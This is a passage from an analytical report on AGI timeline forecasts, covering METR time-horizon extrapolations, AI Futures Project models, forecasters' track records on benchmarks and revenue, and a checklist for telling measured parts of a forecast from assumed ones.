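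The AI Futures Project found other problems itself. Its December 2025 model corrected how the earlier one handled the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms, and fixed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about one year of the shift to new parameter estimates and most of the rest to changes in how it modelled research, compute and staff.

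### From automated coding to AGI

The newer model starts with an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecast has four stages:

1. The forecasters extend METR's time horizon, allowing for changes in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and possible acceleration.
2. They guess what horizon an automated coder needs, which gives a date for automated coding.
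3. They estimate how long AI will then take to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. They call this skill research taste.
4. They estimate how quickly AI will go on to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the project's closest equivalent to AGI.

Only the first stage starts from a measured trend in capabilities. The project calls the last stage, which converts ability at AI research into general ability, very rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote in December that he didn't know whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years.

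By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including METR's new task set, results from new models, and shorter estimated doubling times of 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

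At a constant doubling time of four months, cutting the threshold to a third brings the date forward by a little over six months. Growth accelerates in Kokotajlo's model, so the effect there is probably smaller. The lower threshold therefore explains at most about a third of the year and a half by which his median moved. Opus 4.6 also brought his date forward in two ways, since its METR score supported a faster trend and his experience of it led him to lower the threshold. Counting it in both ways could be right because the score and his experience are different kinds of evidence, though only the score is a measurement.

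In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the update, Lifland calculated that replacing Kokotajlo's threshold of one year with his own of 125 years would move the forecast for the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. The thresholds are about seven doublings apart, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each but take only 14 in this model. The dates are similar partly because both forecasters expect growth to accelerate.

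The strength of that acceleration is very uncertain. In METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced acceleration with a plain exponential in December and changed nothing else, his date moved from 2029 to 2034.

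### Replacing the horizon with something else

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecasters therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

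In the simplest version of the second method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing only the starting estimate.

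| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 2, his median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff in April | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to predict, so the threshold is easier to justify. But present uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, and the dates in the table differ by two and a half years. The growth rate estimate relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median for heavy users of Claude Code and the second is an average from a later survey, so they aren't fully comparable.

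The AI Futures Project finds it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue give similar dates. I give this agreement little weight, because the forecasters chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his settings for the full version.

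The August update, the project's latest, moved the forecasts slightly earlier than April's medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030. Brendan Halstead, who contributed a forecast for the first time, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Kokotajlo had confirmed in comments on the April update that he saw about a 50% chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by July 2029, including the cognitive work of expert mechanical engineers.

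The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project had previously been unclear about whether its dates allowed for regulation or other deliberate delays. Predicting when these systems will actually arrive therefore requires a separate estimate of how long developers or governments will hold them back.

Kwa's model avoids time horizons altogether. It has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. To go from half of the tasks to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of:

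99^(1/v)

Here v is how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to grow by about a thousandfold to 240 millionfold. At his initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full model also allows for slower growth in compute and faster progress from automation, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

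The model therefore still includes a guess about the threshold, as v. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses and says that backtesting the model is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. This is a serious limitation, because nobody can yet check a model of automated AI research against thousands of past forecasts, as Farmer and Lafond could when they tested their error margins.

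Kwa nevertheless thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. These are large exceptions, since people who expect AGI much later often expect progress to stall.

### Does a long horizon on software tasks amount to AGI?

All the dates in the first table are for when an AI reaches a certain time horizon on METR's tasks. They are dates for AGI only if an AI that reaches that time horizon can also do most other kinds of work.

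Astral Codex Ten argues that a moderate horizon would be enough. It points out that most projects take less than a year or can be split into shorter ones, and suggests that many employees of AI companies leave within a year. If a series of people who each stay for less than a year can do valuable work, a series of AIs might too. But new employees learn from colleagues and get better at the job over several months. METR's tasks don't require an AI to learn this way, so a long horizon on them isn't good evidence that it can.

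Even within software, the horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AIs completed easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years. On tasks like these, some AIs may already have passed the one-month threshold, but they still can't do most jobs.

The dates are much later for other kinds of work. METR found a 40- to 100-fold gap for using a computer by looking at the screen. Closing that gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is about 16 to 19 months at the faster rate and about three to three and a half years at the slower one.

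The rough calculation earlier, based on OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks, suggested a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026. From there, the horizon would reach one work-year in about March 2029 if it doubles every 89 days, or about January 2032 if it doubles every 196 days. These dates are 16 months and two years later, respectively, than those in the first table, which used the same threshold and growth rates.

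Better measurements of software horizons can't show how much we can infer from them about AI's ability to do other work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same improvement on benchmarks and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. It cites Lifland and the AI company Mechanize, whose timelines differ largely because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

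## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2030 or 2050, but many forecasters have also made predictions that can be checked now. Those who expected benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue to rise quickly have mostly been right, and many of them underestimated the growth. Forecasters who expected little change in jobs and economic output have also been right so far.

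### Benchmark scores

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mainly in geopolitics). By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

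| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. That supports extrapolation, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

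People who followed AI closely did better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median benchmark forecasts with the actual scores. One of the benchmarks was RE-Bench, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

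| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high.

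Benjamin Todd (2026) is harsher on forecasters, including himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

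The 40% agrees with Epoch AI's result, but the 94% isn't strictly comparable with the forecast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may have caused models' right answers to be marked wrong, so part of the rise could come from the corrections. Todd's forecast was still too low, because the score had passed 32% months before the corrections. "Almost everyone" is too strong, though, because the AI Digest's forecasters had been right about FrontierMath in 2025, and their median was higher than Todd's later forecast for 2026.

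Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch's index, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look stuck shortly before its scores rise quickly.

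Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, while he expected about 6. By his account, it passed 3 hours in April, up from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. METR already had too few long tasks by then, so the exact value is doubtful, but the 3-hour forecast for the end of the year was clearly too low.

Sources give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that LEAP's median expert predicted a score of 14% on the hard problems for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% almost immediately. Todd, who had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, reports a result of 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't name the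 model or the set of problems.

The two figures most likely differ because they come from different sets of problems or different models. The benchmark's problems change every quarter, and the hard set that GPT-5.2 took had only 15. According to a reader's comment under the Institute's post, it solved five, or 33%. Eight would have been 53%. Todd could also have used a score for easier problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 53% for the best model on medium problems and 0% on hard ones, but those results predate his forecast. The forecasts were too low on either figure, but it is harder to say by how much, because each problem is worth nearly seven points and earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

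### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, the researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054, according to Todd. The examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

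Nobody had formally validated the proof when Todd wrote in late October, and he thinks validation could take several years, so the claim can't yet count as a success. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. OpenAI published many of these results with proofs that a computer can check but warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported. If even one result of comparable importance holds up, the median forecast was almost 30 years too late.

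A median of 2054 allows for an early success, but forecasters who give it usually put only a small probability on the first two years. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected such a result. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025.

Which forecasts count as right also depends on how the question is worded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only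 17 forecasters. A correct proof that needed a lot of human help would count for the first question but not the second.

The researchers in AI Impacts' survey were probably not the best placed to predict this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the final analysis included 1,580. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and thinks this left out many researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less. Those researchers would have known most about unreleased models.

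### Revenue and the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasts of revenue were further off than forecasts of most benchmarks. The AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

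Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July. News reports fit his figure. Reuters put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out to have been too optimistic, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year.

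Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most other things have happened more slowly than in the scenario. According to Todd, the AI Futures Project judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast. At that pace, the first 16 months after publication covered about 11 to 14 months of the scenario.

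That is a very good result for such a detailed scenario, but its authors graded it themselves and could grade only the early part. The claims that matter most for AGI are about what happens once AI does most AI research, and they concern 2027 and later.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies are the main group that has been too optimistic, though only slightly. In his view, someone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

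Dario Amodei's best-known missed forecast came in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* cites a later assessment that put the share at major companies at around 25 to 30%. Anthropic has since said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. That figure is self-reported and covers only Anthropic's code, and most software companies probably use AI less.

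Other predictions were further off. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and counted only one as correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Besides Amodei's, the failures were:

- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
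- the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. But three of the four failed predictions are about work or general intelligence, and the only correct one is about a test.

Sceptics are harder to score because few of them give numbers and dates. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling might remain, or none, which is compatible with almost any outcome. Ge and colleagues did make a definite prediction by fitting a sigmoid to METR's data, but it failed almost immediately. The essay that put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand can't be scored for another six years unless AGI arrives sooner.

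One disagreement between a doubter and an optimist is nearly settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the Institute's July 2026 analysis suggested AI had matched superforecasters, and that in September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus contest for the first time.

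Another contest had a slightly different result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. People took the top four individual places. Silver's forecast now looks much too slow. Whether Cowen's has already come true depends on whether AI must match a typical top forecaster or beat the very best.

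### Benchmarks and the economy

Todd and most forecasters on the panel expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and AI has had no large effect on economic output or employment. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, which is a small share but more than the typical forecast of 4%.

The evidence from hiring is ambiguous. People with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. Some LEAP panellists blamed AI for the fall, and others blamed the wider economy. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% until 2040.

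Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI mostly agrees, but says revenue may be a counterexample, because customers presumably pay for something useful.

Revenue can grow rapidly without a visible effect on output, because even $100 billion is only about 0.09% of the world economy. If that revenue tripled every year from July 2026, it would pass 2% in mid-2029. Normal economic growth in 2026 therefore doesn't refute people who expect AGI around 2030, unless they predicted a visible effect by now. Normal growth and employment in 2029 would be much stronger evidence against them.

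The gap also appears in AI research, where forecasters might have least expected it. By the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon on its researchers' own, messier tasks was about 16 minutes in October, compared with more than 3 hours on METR's tasks. AI now beats the human baseline on RE-Bench, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike a project with millions of lines of code.

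Public reaction has also been slower than forecast. The AI Digest's participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

### How much this says about AGI

No forecast of AGI has resolved on terms that everyone accepts, and the current ones probably never will. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 52.4% said that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough. The 2022 tournament tried to avoid this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that an AI company would claim to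 have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. That prediction is easier to check, but a company could make the claim without having built AGI.

Forecasters have revised their dates in opposite directions. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for machines that outperform people at every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, which moved the expected date about 19 years earlier. On Metaculus, the median date for a "weakly general" AI moved later while benchmark scores rose, and by July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, uses a demanding definition of AGI and gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives this century.

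The scored questions also favour people who expect change. The AI Digest wrote its survey to track a view of the future much like *AI 2027*'s, and about half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. People tend to write questions about new benchmarks, where scores are low and have little room to fall. A set of questions about law firms, hospitals and factories might have made the cautious forecasters look better.

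Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks before. An Open Philanthropy analysis found that they did so in an earlier Metaculus contest with prize money, and *Language models surprised us* describes how ChatGPT and GPT-4 caught many machine-learning experts off guard. But in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged the milestone forecasts that 352 researchers made in 2016 to be about right overall. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018. That record is respectable, but it is weak evidence about AGI because the report's authors choose how difficult their predictions are.

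The last 18 months count as one episode rather than many independent tests, because reasoning models pushed up most of the scores together. The 2022 tournament shows why independence matters. Experts gave the four AI results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as superforecasters did. If the results were independent, someone who began with even odds would multiply these ratios and get odds of 65 to 1 that the experts were the better guides to AI progress. If all four reflect a single surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

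Being right about benchmarks also doesn't make someone right about AGI. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks. Of the people with long timelines, only those who expected slow progress on benchmarks have been wrong, not those who doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

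The table shows how this changes the weights of a reader who starts out undecided between three views. The probabilities in the third column are invented, but their 3 to 1 ratio comes from the tournament. To update, the reader multiplies each view's starting weight by the probability of what happened under that view, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| View | Weight before | Probability it gave to the benchmark results | Weight after |
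|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks rise fast, AGI is near | 33% | 30% | 43% |
| Benchmarks rise fast, AGI is far off | 33% | 30% | 43% |
| Benchmarks rise slowly, AGI is far off | 33% | 10% | 14% |

The reader's trust in the view that AGI is near rises from 33% to 43%. A reader who left out the second view and started with even odds between the other two would go from 50% to 75%. This justifies a modest increase in trust in forecasts of AGI, and a larger increase for the same people's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. To choose between the first two views, we need forecasts about work outside benchmarks. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030, including one about how many people in rich countries are still in the labour force.

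## How can one tell the measured parts of a forecast from the assumed ones?

Forecasts of AGI usually mix measurements with guesses, often in the same paragraph and with the same confidence. A reader can separate them by asking of each sentence what evidence could support it.

### Five kinds of statement

| Kind | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An AI passed six of its eight attempts at a task. | Records of the attempts that outsiders can inspect |
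| Fitted curve | The AI's 50% time horizon is 12 hours. | The data, the equation, a margin of error and a comparison with other curves |
| Tested extrapolation | The longest horizon will double within a year. | Earlier forecasts made the same way over the same distance, and how far they missed |
| Translation | An AI that can do day-long software tasks can do day-long legal tasks. | Results for the same AIs on both kinds of task |
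| Stipulated threshold | AGI needs a horizon of one work-year. | Only arguments, because nobody can measure it before AGI exists |

An extrapolation over a longer distance than anyone has tested is an assumption, however well the curve fits the past.

People often present estimates as measurements, usually without meaning to. A 12-hour time horizon sounds like something a tester timed, but it comes from a fitted curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Even the task lengths are partly estimates. In METR's original study, people failed a task if they hadn't finished it after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. The study therefore couldn't time anyone on a longer task, and it probably underestimated the length of tasks that take close to eight hours, because only the faster people's times counted. A good way to recognise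 a fitted value is to ask whether anyone could have written the number down during the test.

A fitted curve is also easy to mistake for a forecast when it is stated without dates. "Horizons double every four months" sounds as if the trend will always hold. Writing "horizons doubled every four months from 2024 to 2026" makes clear that the data end in 2026 and that any later doubling is extrapolation.

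An extrapolation needs its own track record. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared models' general capability scores with their METR time horizons and predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR published a result. METR then reported at least 16 hours. The prediction succeeded, but this was only a partial test because METR had too few long tasks to show whether 16 hours was too low.

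A change of wording often hides a translation, such as when "software tasks" becomes "tasks" a few sentences later. According to Naam, some people estimate time horizons from Epoch's capability index, using the rule that five extra points double the 80% horizon. He compared such estimates with how AI performs on real work inside two companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the 80% horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google, which was about nine minutes. Part of the gap arises because an expert can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR timed. Even after allowing for the full tenfold difference, the estimate for OpenAI would be about three times too long.

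An assumed threshold is hardest to notice when it is described precisely. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. No benchmark score corresponds to this description, so no trend can show when AI will meet it.

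An AGI threshold is still an assumption when it is put on a numerical scale. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal to score AI in ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. A straight line through these two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. The scores are measured, but the straight-line trend is assumed, since a straight line can be drawn through any two points, and the people who proposed the scale chose what 100% means.

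### Six checks

Once the sentences are sorted, these checks show how far to trust the forecast. Their order matters because refitting a curve is pointless until one knows what it measures.

1. Name the quantity and its source. METR defines a time horizon by a success rate and measures it on software tasks, so a forecast that uses it should mention both. If a forecaster can't name any measured quantity, the date is a personal judgement.

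2. Refit the curve over other periods and with other shapes. Sarma and colleagues give two dates for AI that can do week-long projects: the late 2020s on METR's long-run trend, and late 2026 or early 2027 on the recent one. The margin of error from a single fit doesn't cover this difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's current doubling time at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. For growth from 12 hours to two work-weeks, the ends of that interval give dates five months apart. METR's rates since 2024 and since 2019 give dates almost ten months apart.

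3. Compare the distance of the forecast with the length of the data. Errors grow with distance, so a growth rate measured since 2024 is a much better guide to 2027 than to 2035.

4. Ask what drives the trend. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and it saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This matters for a forecast because spending can't outgrow the economy for long, while AI's help with research might keep increasing.

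5. Ask what result in the next year would count against the forecast. In October 2024, Yann LeCun said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer. Short of AGI itself, nothing that happens in 2027 could show that he was wrong.

6. Change one assumption at a time and see how far the date moves. If it moves by a few months, the assumption hardly matters. If it moves by decades, the forecast is mostly a restatement of that assumption.

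### Anthropic's forecast of week-long tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains a short forecast that many people have repeated. The table sorts its claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| The length of task that AI can "reliably complete" has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven. | Fitted curve |
| Its models managed 4-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. | Fitted values that read like observations |
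| If the trend holds, tasks that take days could come into range in 2026. | Extrapolation over about half a year |
| In 2027, AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. | Extrapolation over 6 to 18 months, and a translation if "tasks" means more than software |

Anthropic says in a footnote that the quantity is METR's 50% time horizon. The word "reliably" is misleading, because the AI fails half the time on tasks of that length.

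Anthropic also gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as an hour and a half, whereas METR first put it at 50 minutes and now puts it at an hour. Growth slows from about 22-fold in the first year to 8-fold in the second with Anthropic's figure, and from 15-fold to 12-fold with METR's current one, so these three models don't show that progress is accelerating. The evidence for acceleration comes from the comparison with the older seven-month trend.

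The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the date. The baseline starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and defines "weeks" as two work-weeks (80 hours).

| Assumption | AI can do tasks that take weeks |
|---|---|
| Doubling every four months, 50% success | January 2027 |
| Doubling every seven months | September 2027 |
| "Weeks" means four work-weeks | May 2027 |
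| 80% success, starting from about 4 hours for Mythos Preview | August 2027 |
| OpenAI researchers' own tasks, starting from a rough 2.2 hours in October 2026 | July 2028 |

For METR's software tasks, the forecast date stays in 2027 under any one of three changes: a slower trend, a longer task or a higher success rate. A seven-month doubling time and 80% success together would move it to September 2028. Changing only the kind of work also moves it into 2028.

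In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR provided an early test by updating the graph with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week. Astra came out in September. If task length doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 40 hours, or one work-week, by that month. Doubling every seven months would have given 24 hours.

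Anthropic's claim about tasks that take days has probably come true, and extrapolating the faster trend gave the better prediction. The match is less precise than it looks, because "about a work-week" is a rounded, second-hand figure. METR also changed the tasks, and earlier changes like this have shifted its estimates.

Anthropic says the trend could stop if scaling doesn't produce good research judgement, or if shortages of chips or electricity hold developers back. It considers a stall unlikely, partly because "we have not yet seen that curve bend". The lack of a bend so far is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve also looks exponential until it is close to bending.

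As written, the forecast is almost impossible to refute. If progress slows, the condition "if this trend holds" isn't met, and even if the trend holds, "could" allows for the predicted result not to happen. A testable version would be that a public model will reach an 80-hour horizon on METR's tasks by September 2027. If none does, growth since February 2026 will have been slower than even the old trend of doubling every seven months.

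A forecast is weak where it extends measured results to other kinds of work. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

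Anthropic has some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that AI has better research judgement than people. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The results also don't show that an AI able to do two-week software tasks could manage two weeks of open-ended research.

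### A forecast of less than one in a thousand

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical essay from November 2025, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand. Its forecast is a good one to audit because few sceptics give both a date and a probability.

| The author's claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar practised StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years, and people need far less. | Observation |
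| No language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. | Presented as an observation, but nobody can check every field |
| AI that learns this slowly can't keep up with real jobs. | Translation from a game to work, and from AlphaStar to language models |
| AGI has to learn quickly from little data. | Stipulated threshold |
| The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is well below one in a thousand. | Personal judgement |

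The author names a measurable quantity, the amount of practice an AI needs to reach a given level. But the argument relies mainly on one system, so there is no trend to refit over other periods. The forecast extends seven years ahead without a series of measurements to support it. Sceptics would rightly object if someone predicted AGI by 2032 from a single system's results.

The essay does better than Anthropic's forecast on causes because it names a specific obstacle, slow learning, and researchers can test whether AI is overcoming it. Results since then have mostly gone against the author, as AI has become much better at working out unfamiliar games and has produced new mathematics with computer-checkable proofs. But AI has yet to show that it can learn a job over several months, so the main argument could still be right.

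The author's probability, below one in a thousand, is much harder to defend. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the author is wrong about slow learning ruling out AGI, and that in that case AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving by 2032. That alone gives 0.5%, five times the author's upper limit. With the same 10%, the author would have to be more than 99% sure of the argument to stay below that limit. Few arguments about AI justify that much confidence, since AI has already done things that superforecasters thought very unlikely.

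A sceptic with the same concerns could make a less dramatic but better-supported forecast. They could predict, for example, that METR's staff will still judge fewer than half of AI-designed tests useful at the end of 2027. A result could prove that prediction wrong within about a year.

By the same standard, Anthropic's forecast for 2027 is well supported as a claim about software and the sceptical essay's probability is not, partly because Anthropic predicted something much easier to measure. Anthropic's earlier forecast of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners has the same faults as the essay, because it also depends on an untested translation and an unmeasured threshold.

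### RAND's recommendations

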